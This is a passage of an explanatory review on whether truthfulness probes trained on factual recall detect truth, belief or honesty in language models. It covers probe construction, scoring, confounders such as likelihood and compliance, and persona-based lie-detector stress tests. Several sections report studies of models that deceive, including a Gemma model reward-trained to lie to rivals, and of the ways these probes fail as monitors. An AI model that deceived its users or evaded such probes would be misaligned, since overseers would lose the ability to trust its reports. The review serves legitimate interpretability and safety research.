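# Do truthfulness probes trained on factual recall work on contested, moral and self-referential claims?

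## How a truthfulness probe is built and tested

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state, the numbers the model computes while processing a statement, to predict whether the statement is true. The language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and the probe does not change it. Researchers want such a tool because a model's output is an unreliable guide to what the model has learned. A network that imitates human writing will repeat human mistakes, and one trained on human ratings may learn to write falsehoods that the raters miss. If the network's internal state contains the information that a statement is false, a probe might recover it even when the output is wrong.

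Most of these probes are trained on simple facts that a model can recall, such as which country a city is in. People often want to use them for harder questions, such as whether a model accepts a moral judgement, holds a political opinion, or has undisclosed goals. Whether a recall-trained probe measures anything on such claims depends on what it learned in training, and therefore on how it was built and tested.

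Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes by training simple classifiers on the internals of image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) later looked for truth in language models without using labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The next year, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, trained a small neural network on labelled sentences and tested it on topics absent from its training data. Critics soon found that such probes broke down on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded by narrowing the question to whether models represent the truth of clear, simple and unambiguous statements in a consistent way.

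### Activations, layers and the final token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's current list with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to that list. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. An activation is a vector, or a point in a space with many dimensions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 320 activations, and a probe normally uses just one of them.

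Probes are usually trained on the activations over a statement's last token. In these models, a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in "The city of Paris is in France." the activations over "Paris" cannot depend on "France", while those over the full stop can depend on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark also had experimental evidence for this choice. They gave Llama-2-13B two worked examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and had it judge whether the statement was true. Then they reran the prompt, each time overwriting one activation with its counterpart from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and recorded how far the verdict moved towards TRUE. The activations that mattered were those over the city name, over the end of the statement with its full stop, and at the last position of the prompt, just before the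 model's answer. Marks and Tegmark took the activations at the end of the statement to store its truth value, and they trained their probes on those activations at layer 15.

The choice of layer is less settled. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers and got their best results from the 20th in one model and the 16th in another. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compute the ratio of the distance between the true and false groups to the spread within each group, and use the layer where this ratio peaks. Poulis and colleagues computed the same ratio and found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks. Their probes could separate true from false statements at early layers for simple facts, but only at much later layers for arithmetic. When an experiment reports results from a single layer, a probe that fails on a new kind of claim may therefore just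 be using the wrong layer for that claim.

### Fitting the classifier

To build a probe, researchers label a set of statements true or false, run the model on each one, and store the activation at the chosen layer and token. They then fit a classifier to predict the labels from the stored activations alone, without the text, and test it on statements not used in the fitting.

The commonest classifier is logistic regression:

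p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The activation is *a*, *w* is a vector of the same length and *b* is a single number. The product w·a is the sum of the two vectors' entries multiplied pairwise, and it measures how far the activation lies along the direction *w*. The sigmoid function σ converts w·a + b into a number *p* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for statements labelled "true" and close to 0 for the rest. The trained vector *w* is the truth direction. The number *b* sets the threshold, since *p* exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·a + b is above zero.

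Marks and Tegmark prefer a method that needs no optimisation at all. Their mass-mean probe takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The vector θ takes the place of *w*, and the threshold can sit halfway between the two averages. (For test statements from the same dataset as the training data they add a correction for the way activations vary within each group.)

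Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that four training statements gave these invented values:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Mass-mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 2) | +1 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (5, 4) | +9 |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (1, 3) | −4 |
| Lima is in France | false | (1, 1) | −6 |

The true statements average (4, 3) and the false ones (1, 2), so θ = (3, 1). The midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 2.5), and its dot product with θ is 3 × 2.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 10, so b = −10. This gives the scores in the last column. A fifth statement, "Baghdad is in Iraq", has activation (3, 3). Its score is 9 + 3 − 10 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe classes it as true.

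Logistic regression would separate the same four points with a different line. If it runs to convergence with no penalty on large weights, it finds the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which is (1, 0), with the boundary where the first number equals 2. It still classifies the fifth statement as true. It would also classify a sixth statement at (2.5, 1) as true, while the mass-mean probe would give that statement a score of −1.5 and classify it as false. Both probes classify every training statement correctly, so the training data can't show which is right about the sixth.

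Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can find a direction that differs from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with it. They tested this by shifting activations along each probe's direction and measuring how the model's own verdicts on statements about Spanish translations changed. In Llama-2-13B, using directions learned from statements about cities, the mass-mean shift moved false statements 77 percent of the way to the verdict the model gives on true ones, compared with 13 percent for logistic regression. In the 70B model, the figures were 58 and 55 percent, so the case for the mass-mean direction is much stronger in the smaller model.

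Labels are not strictly necessary. The method of Burns and colleagues, Contrast-Consistent Search, replaces them with a constraint from logic. It completes each yes-no question both ways, which gives a pair of statements x⁺ and x⁻, and fits the sigmoid formula so as to make the sum of two quantities small:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² and min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first loss term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution in which both are 0.5. To stop the probe from just detecting the word "yes", the researchers first subtract the average activation of the "yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "no" versions. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. The two terms separate the statements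 into two groups but don't identify which group is true, and the researchers reported whichever labelling scored better.

### The training statements

Two collections supply most of the data for recall-trained probes. Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset has 6,084 sentences on six topics. Marks and Tegmark built several smaller datasets, each with a fixed template.

| Set | Statements | A true item | A false item |
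|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (Marks and Tegmark) | 1,496 | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | The city of Baghdad is in China. |
| Spanish-English translations (Marks and Tegmark) | 354 | The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine". | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". |
| Number comparisons (Marks and Tegmark) | 1,980 | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. |
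| Chemical elements (Azaria and Mitchell) | 930 | The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1. | Indium is in the Lanthanide group. |
| Scientific facts (Azaria and Mitchell) | 612 | The Earth's tides come mainly from the moon's gravity. | Ice sinks in water due to its higher density. |

Bao and colleagues, like several other groups, also use a set of statements that pair chemical elements with symbols, such as the true statement that indium's symbol is "In" and the false statement that it is "As".

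To make false statements for most topics, Azaria and Mitchell took a table of facts and swapped in a value from another row. Marks and Tegmark drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it appears among the true statements. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might have been true more often than not, and a probe could have scored well by recognising the word. One of the two researchers, a Spanish speaker, also checked the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation.

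Factual recall suits this work for two reasons. The answers are not in dispute, so when the probe's output differs from the label, the label is almost certainly right. The model has also very probably learned the answers, so a failure points to the probe rather than to a gap in what the model learned. Azaria and Mitchell's results suggest how much this second condition matters. On Llama-2-7B, their classifier reached 92 percent accuracy on cities but only 69 percent on chemical elements, which they suspect is because the models' training text contained much more about cities.

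The first condition, that the statements be uncontroversial, is hard to meet. One of the dataset's sample items concerns which country Sevastopol is in. Most governments agree that it is in Ukraine, but Russia has held the city since 2014 and claims it as its own. One such item does not distort the averages. A larger limitation, which Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, is that their data cannot distinguish true statements from statements that are uncontroversial, widely believed, or believed by educated people. These categories coincide for city locations but differ for moral and political claims, and nothing in the training data pushed the probe towards one of them over the others.

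### Truth, belief and honesty

Even if a probe has found something better than popularity, a high score could still mean that the statement is true, that the model believes it, or that the speaker is being honest. "Belief" here is a working term for what a model consistently represents as true and uses in its answers, with no implication about consciousness. Azaria and Mitchell mention a generated sentence that puts Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, in Niger. Imagine a model that has this wrong consistently:

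| Situation | Is the statement true? | Does the model believe it? | Is the speaker honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks where Tiztoutine is, and the model writes "Niger" | no | yes | yes |
| An operator tells the model to mislead the user, and it writes "Morocco" | yes | no | no |
| A user asks for a wrong answer as a game, and the model writes "Morocco" | yes | no | yes, since it misleads nobody |
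| A researcher feeds in the sentence "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" | yes | no | the model asserts nothing |

In the second row, the model lies but happens to say something true, so a perfect truth detector would give the sentence a high score and a perfect belief detector would give it a low one. The third row shows a case where belief and honesty differ. Nearly all probes trained on factual recall are trained in the situation shown in the fourth row.

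Ren, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. Their own test, described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), has more than 1,500 examples. It first elicits what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

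The early probing papers do not always distinguish between truth, belief and lying. Marks and Tegmark want to know whether a model believes a statement, but they train their probes on whether the statement is true. Truth labels can stand in for belief only when the model knows the answers. Azaria and Mitchell mention lying in their title, but their test on a model's own output used 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, wrote by always choosing the most likely next word. The model had been given no reason to deceive, so the false sentences are mistakes, and detecting them is little evidence that a probe can detect lies.

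Burns and colleagues came closer to separating what a model believes from what it outputs. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. With UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe was therefore tracking something other than the coming output. The experiment could not show whether that was belief or truth, because the researchers scored the probe against the correct answers.

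### Scoring a probe

The easiest test uses new statements from the training dataset. Marks and Tegmark train on 80 percent of a set and test on the other 20. Azaria and Mitchell use a harder test, holding out a whole topic. Transfer is harder still, because the probe is applied to a different kind of statement without retraining. The details of the split also matter. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, keep the right and wrong versions of each medical fact on the same side of the split, so that the probe is never tested on a fact it was trained on.

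Several controls check whether probes score well for the wrong reasons. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, and their probes dropped from perfect scores to roughly chance, so the probes cannot find a truth direction in just any network. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels and got the same result. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording of the statements, without using a language model. They were right 46 percent of the time on the city statements, no better than chance, but 99 percent of the time on "larger than" statements, presumably because a sentence that opens with a number in the nineties is nearly always true. A perfect probe score on the "larger than" dataset is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth. Transfer to a different kind of statement is much better evidence. When Garg trained the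 classifiers on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations, they were right 49 percent of the time, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had reached 97 percent.

These experiments repeatedly use two measures, AUROC and balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. In the worked example every true statement outscores every false one, so the AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the probe tends to rank false items above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found values near 0 when they took early-layer probes from plain city statements to negated ones. Balanced accuracy is based on the probe's verdicts rather than its ranking. It is the average of the share of true items that the probe calls true and the share of false items that it calls false. If 90 of 100 statements are true, a probe that always answers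 "true" has 90 percent ordinary accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that operate software tools, selects its probe layers by balanced accuracy because this measure is less sensitive to imbalanced data.

AUROC and balanced accuracy can disagree sharply. Suppose rewriting the four training statements in a chattier style adds the same vector, (−3, −1), to every activation. Each score then drops by 10, to −9 and −1 for the true statements and −14 and −16 for the false ones. Every true statement still scores higher than every false one, so AUROC remains 1. But all four scores are now below the threshold of 0, so the probe classifies every statement as false and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. The direction still transfers to the new style, and moving the threshold to −12 would bring balanced accuracy back to 1.

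Real probes behave similarly. On sentences written by OPT-6.7b, Azaria and Mitchell's best classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64 percent at the standard cut-off of 0.5. They then used 30 percent of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71 percent. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook prose and tested them on the same kind of medical statement written in the style of patients, clinical notes and internet chat. AUROC fell by about 0.1, from an average of 0.78. For one of the models, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a raw output of 0.9 from such a probe can't be read as a 90 percent chance that a statement is true.

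Resetting a threshold for new material requires labelled examples of that material. These are easy to get for city names or exam questions, but contested claims have no answer key that all sides accept. So even if a probe ranks contested claims sensibly, there is no agreed score at which a claim starts to count as "true".

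## What a probe may detect instead of truth

A probe trained on factual recall learns whatever separates the statements labelled "true" from those labelled "false", and truth is only one property that does. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also a likely piece of text, something nearly everyone believes, and what a helpful model would answer if asked. Properties like these are confounders because they correlate with truth in the training data, and a probe may learn one of them instead. Such a probe would score just as well on new city statements and would go wrong only on true statements that lack the property or false statements that have it.

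### The confounders

Each row of the table gives a pair of statements that would separate one confounder from truth.

| Confounder | True, but lacks the property | False, but has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Likely text: the model gives the wording a high probability | The city of Paris is not in Japan. | The city of Paris is not in France. |
| Common opinion: most people would agree | Humans have more than five senses. | Humans have exactly five senses. |
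| The model's next answer: the model is about to say it | "The flag is 1", when the flag is 1 and the model is about to lie | "The flag is 0", in the same situation |
| Compliance: the reply does what the instructions demand | "(13)" as the sum of 7 and 6, when the instructions demand square brackets | "[11]", in the same situation |
| A persona's belief: the character that the model is playing believes it | "7 × 6 is 42", from a model playing someone who thinks it is 13 | "7 × 6 is 13", from the same model |

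A probe may detect probable text instead of truth, because language models are trained to predict text. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of their statements and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns them. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, so a probe that measured only probability would have done very well on both. Inserting "not" reversed the correlations, to −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Llama 2 models therefore seem to represent something about truth beyond the plausibility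 of the text.

One of Marks and Tegmark's results fits this less well. Shifting activations along the mass-mean direction for likely text moved Llama-2-13B's verdicts on false translations 70 percent of the way to its verdicts on true ones, almost as far as the direction learned from cities did. They suspect this happened because truth and probability are tightly linked in the translation data, but they list the result among their open questions. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also concede that their truth probes may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief.

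Models do have at least one reason to represent truth as well. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which every subject has one correct attribute, some texts contain random errors, and two statements in the same text tend to be right or wrong together. Inferring early whether a text is truthful helps a model predict the second statement, and true and false statements did become linearly separable in this setting. But the information that helps prediction here is whether the text is reliable, which is not quite the same as whether a given sentence is true.

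Burns and colleagues' misleading examples showed that a probe's output can differ from the model's next answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that most such gaps reflected differences in confidence rather than hidden knowledge. It compared probes with the direct answers of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probe's lead in accuracy over GPT-J's answers ranged from less than one percentage point on one set to about 20 on another. On two of the three sets, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other when both were confident. When they disagreed, one of them usually had low confidence, and the probe's confidence matched its accuracy better than the model's did.

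*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) looked at cases where the correct answer and the model's own judgement clearly conflict. Classifiers trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This is a failure for a truth detector, but it is less of a problem for reading a model's beliefs, because the classifier is following the model's judgement.

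*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that training labels can fail to determine what a probe detects. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, such as the value of an access flag, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. Jayabahu fitted probes only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the required answer are always the same, so the labels cannot determine which of the two a probe has learned. With rivals, the two are always opposites. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that reward training had taught to lie to every rival, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the true value.

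The experiment has limits. The better probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit, and it had about twice as many training examples. The ambiguity also does not force a probe to invert. In two other models, which gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Because the Gemma model always lied to rivals, its results cannot show whether the inverted probe followed the answer the task required or the answer the model was about to give.

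### Levinstein and Herrmann's argument

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on negated statements. The paper also makes an argument, independent of that experiment, about what any such probe could establish.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30b, reading from three late layers. Trained on other topics, it classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts correctly. On negated versions of such statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18 percent, so ignoring negation doesn't fully explain the errors. They then added 550 labelled, negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original scientific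 statements. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

Contrast-Consistent Search, the method of Burns and colleagues that needs no labels, did no better. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on statements paired with their negations, it satisfied its training objective almost perfectly, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. It had learned to detect "not", although the researchers had subtracted each group's average to prevent this.

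Better training data can partly fix failures like these. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training set improved their probes on other negated statements. The conceptual argument is harder to answer because it concerns which data anyone could use.

A supervised probe learns to predict labels, so researchers can train it only on statements they can label without dispute. That rules out "We are morally responsible for our choices", "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase" and even "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, many properties coincide or nearly coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, including "true and easy to verify online", "true and socially acceptable to assert", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that detected any of these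 properties would have scored well on their original datasets.

Researchers can eliminate some of these candidates by adding statements where the property and truth differ, as they did with negation. Others are harder to eliminate. To separate "true" from "accepted by the scientific community", the training set would need true statements that scientists reject, and nobody could label those reliably. Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which is not clearly true. If a dataset labels enough such claims "true", a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

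Even a probe that is always right might not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is systematically wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing whatever the uncle predicts. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle believes his own forecasts and buys and sells on them. Similarly, a probe could use information in a model's activations to reach correct verdicts, even if the model itself never uses those verdicts.

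Training without labels would allow much more varied data, including disputed claims, but logical consistency is too weak a constraint to single out truth. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both add up to one, and the same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that Contrast-Consistent Search has this weakness. For any yes-no feature *h* of the questions, coded as 0 or 1, a probe can output *h* for the "yes" version of each question and 1 − *h* for the "no" version. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The confidence term, min{h, 1 − h}², is also zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. Any such feature therefore fits the objective as well as truth does.

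In practice, the feature the method finds depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and inserted a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews. Training the probes on labels would have prevented this mistake, because random opinions do not reliably match the labels. But a probe trained on labels could still learn to predict an opinion that agrees with them throughout the training set.

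High accuracy on recall data is therefore not enough to establish that a probe detects truth. Only further tests can show whether a given probe has learned something else.

### Four conditions for a belief

A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), proposes four conditions that those tests should check before anyone counts a representation inside a model as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

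| Condition | What it requires | What recall data can test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The verdicts read from the model are mostly correct where it should know the answer | Directly, but for settled facts only |
| Coherence | Rewordings get the same verdict, negations get the opposite one, and the method also works on statements joined by "and" or "or" | For statements built out of recalled facts |
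| Uniformity | The same representation, read in the same way, works in every subject area | Between kinds of recalled fact only |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in producing its output | For the model's verdicts on recalled facts |

Herrmann and Levinstein defend testing for accuracy by comparing it to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker has true beliefs about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. For the same reason, "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" don't belong in an accuracy test, though Herrmann and Levinstein say that these are the kind of questions on which people would like to know what models think. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a believer should not hold that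 it is both even and odd. However, common opinion can also be coherent, so passing this test does not show that a probe detects truth.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers alter the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Marks and Tegmark found such a change when their shifts turned verdicts of FALSE into TRUE. Jayabahu's results show why this test is needed in addition to accuracy. The direction they tested in the lying Gemma model ranked the secret bit perfectly, but pushing activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful at the layers and strengths tested. The test is harder to interpret when the model's output is more than a simple verdict, because a model trying to deceive also does better with true beliefs.

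Uniformity, meaning that a model represents truth the same way across subjects, is the condition that matters most for moral, political and self-referential claims. If a model encodes truth along one direction for all subjects, researchers can find that direction with city statements and then use it on claims that have no answer key. Otherwise, a city-trained probe's score on a moral claim may mean nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein consider uniformity violated even when a model uses the same line in activation space for two subjects, if "true" is at opposite ends. They also allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, without any single representation of it, and they saw weak evidence for this in the different directions that Marks and Tegmark found for plain and negated city statements.

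Recall data can only show uniformity among recalled facts, and researchers can't score a probe on contested claims without first knowing what the model believes about them. They can instead test the probe indirectly, by using questions with known answers and changing the context so that the confounders point to the wrong answer.

### Personas that deny established facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) runs such a test by having models adopt personas, which are characters set by the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). Five of the 15 personas come from the real world (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a wizard from *Harry Potter* and a Party member from *1984*) and five from history (such as a medieval physician and a phlogiston chemist). Each persona answered 77 to 135 yes-no questions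 on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each answered all 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. A language model filtered the answers, and one researcher then checked the remaining questions, labels and responses by hand.

The aim is to recover the model's default belief, the answer it consistently gives in its usual assistant role when it has no incentive to lie. By this standard, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it writes that the Moon landing was filmed in Hollywood, even though the character is sincere. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. Whether playing a role also changes what the model represents as true is a separate question.

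In the first version of the test, each answer comes after the system prompt that produced it. A probe could score perfectly by detecting the persona prompt, because every false answer comes after one and no true answer does. The second version removes this clue by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. It also makes several confounders correlate negatively with truth, since the true answer is now less likely than the false one, contradicts the persona and disobeys the instruction to play it.

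To find out which confounder causes a failure, von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests:

- **Likelihood** (200 replies). The prompt is a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer, and the earlier rounds contain mostly wrong answers. The model therefore expects another, and the false reply was the likelier one in every pair.
- **Persona belief** (200 replies). The model plays a character such as Nora, who privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13. The instructions add that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
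- **Compliance** (400 replies). The instructions demand a number in square brackets, or in parentheses. The correct number always appears in the wrong kind of bracket and the incorrect number in the right kind.

The researchers tested earlier probes and one of their own. The plain recall-trained probe is a logistic regression trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements, with and without "not". Including both forms is the usual remedy for probes that fail on negation. The chat-format version is trained on the same statements, presented as the model's replies to a request for a fact, and reads the activation at the marker that ends the reply. The figures are AUROCs, and the persona figures are averages over all 15 personas.

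| Model and probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chat-format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B, plain | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.956 | 0.906 | 0.050 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat-format | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.836 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
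| Gemma 3 27B, new probe | 0.945 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 4 31B, plain | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.592 | 0.001 | 0.514 |
| Gemma 4 31B, chat-format | 0.672 | 0.215 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 4 31B, new probe | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, both recall-trained probes do well on the likelihood test, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's conclusion that truth and plausible text are distinct. On the compliance test, however, one of them has an AUROC of 0.070, meaning it ranks the false reply above the true one 93 percent of the time. With 200 true and 200 false replies, a probe that carried no information would usually score within about 0.06 of 0.5, so this probe is responding strongly to something that runs opposite to truth in this test. Jayabahu points out that when two labels are exact opposites, a probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.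 The same probe therefore detects compliance with an AUROC of 0.930. Reversing its sign would not make it a truth detector, because its AUROC on the likelihood test would then fall from 0.982 to 0.018.

The plain probe cannot have learned this from instructions, because its training data contains only bare statements. The direction that separates true from false city statements in Llama must already overlap with whatever separates obedient from disobedient replies. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from the later stages of training, which teach models to be honest, so that a dishonest reply breaks the rules. The probe may also respond to something broader, such as whether a reply is acceptable. The reply "(13)" gives the right number but could still count as unacceptable, because it is not what the instructions asked for.

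Most of the earlier probes had the same weakness. On Llama, all but one fell below 0.5 on compliance, and the exception was inverted on the ordinary persona test. Several also did much worse when both answers followed the persona prompt. A probe that reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. The presence of text that the model would not have written in that context does not fully explain the drop, because ten probes averaged 0.798 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, compared with 0.676 after the persona prompts.

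The plain probe's persona scores were poor because of the position at which it was read. With the same training data, moving that position from the last token of the statement to the end-of-reply marker raised its two persona scores on Llama from 0.628 and 0.607 to 0.900 and 0.898, but its compliance score rose only to 0.164. With identical training statements, the chat-format probe is completely inverted on persona belief in Gemma 3 and perfect on it in Gemma 4. Which confounder a probe learns therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so a probe that passes a test on one model needs to be tested again on another.

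### Training against compliance

The new probe in the table still learns from simple facts about city locations, Spanish translations and the symbols of chemical elements. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions for which the instructions demand the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt might tell the model always to answer "No" when the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both replies and labels "Yes" as true. All three models assigned the wrong answer demanded by the instructions more than 99 percent of the two replies' combined probability, so the true reply in these examples is less likely and also breaks the instructions. A variant without the chemical elements as a separate topic scored almost the same, which suggests that the improvement comes from the contrary instructions rather than the extra subject matter.

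The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are weak evidence for the new probe because its training data were designed to rule out those two confounders, and the researchers say the scores are unsurprising. Persona belief is a better test, since none of the training examples describes a character with private beliefs. The persona tests are better still because they involve different subjects and longer answers. The new probe is the only one that scores at least 0.900 on both of them in all three models. On Gemma 3 with the shared persona prompt, however, it scored 0.900, while a probe trained on a much larger set of truthful and dishonest replies scored 0.934. These tests cannot settle whether broader training data can produce a general probe.

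The new probe still scored lowest on a fictional character in every model and in both versions of the test. On Llama, it scored 0.892 for the *Harry Potter* wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation when both answers followed the persona prompt, compared with 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 for the wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that because these worlds are internally consistent and the training text describes them at length, the model's information about them is entangled with its information about the real world.

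There are probably more confounders than the three tested. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, which would normally count as passing. But it scored 0.171 when both answers came after the persona prompt, so something other than those three properties, at least as the tests measure them, was inverting its output.

These experiments do not separate truth from common opinion. The personas deny things that science and most educated people accept, and the researchers discarded any question that the ordinary assistant answered incorrectly. Truth, expert consensus and the model's default belief therefore agree on every remaining question. A probe that detected only what educated people accept could pass all five tests, and on a contested moral or political claim it would detect the prevailing opinion, if there was one.

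## Transfer between kinds of factual statement

A probe that fails on plain facts outside its training set is very unlikely to work on moral or political claims. How well a probe trained on factual recall transfers to other kinds of fact depends on the wording of the statement, the layer probed, the number of reasoning steps and the situation in which the model makes the statement.

### Negation

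Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers did worse than chance on sentences containing "not". In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation based on two directions they found in the activation spaces of Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. True statements lie further than false ones along the general direction, t_G, whether they are affirmative or negated. True affirmative statements also lie further than false ones along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, but the order is reversed for negated statements.

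A simplified formula for the activation *a* captures both:

a = m + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here *m* is the average activation of statements with the same polarity, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | τ | p | Position relative to m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Peru | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
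| Paris is not in Peru | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

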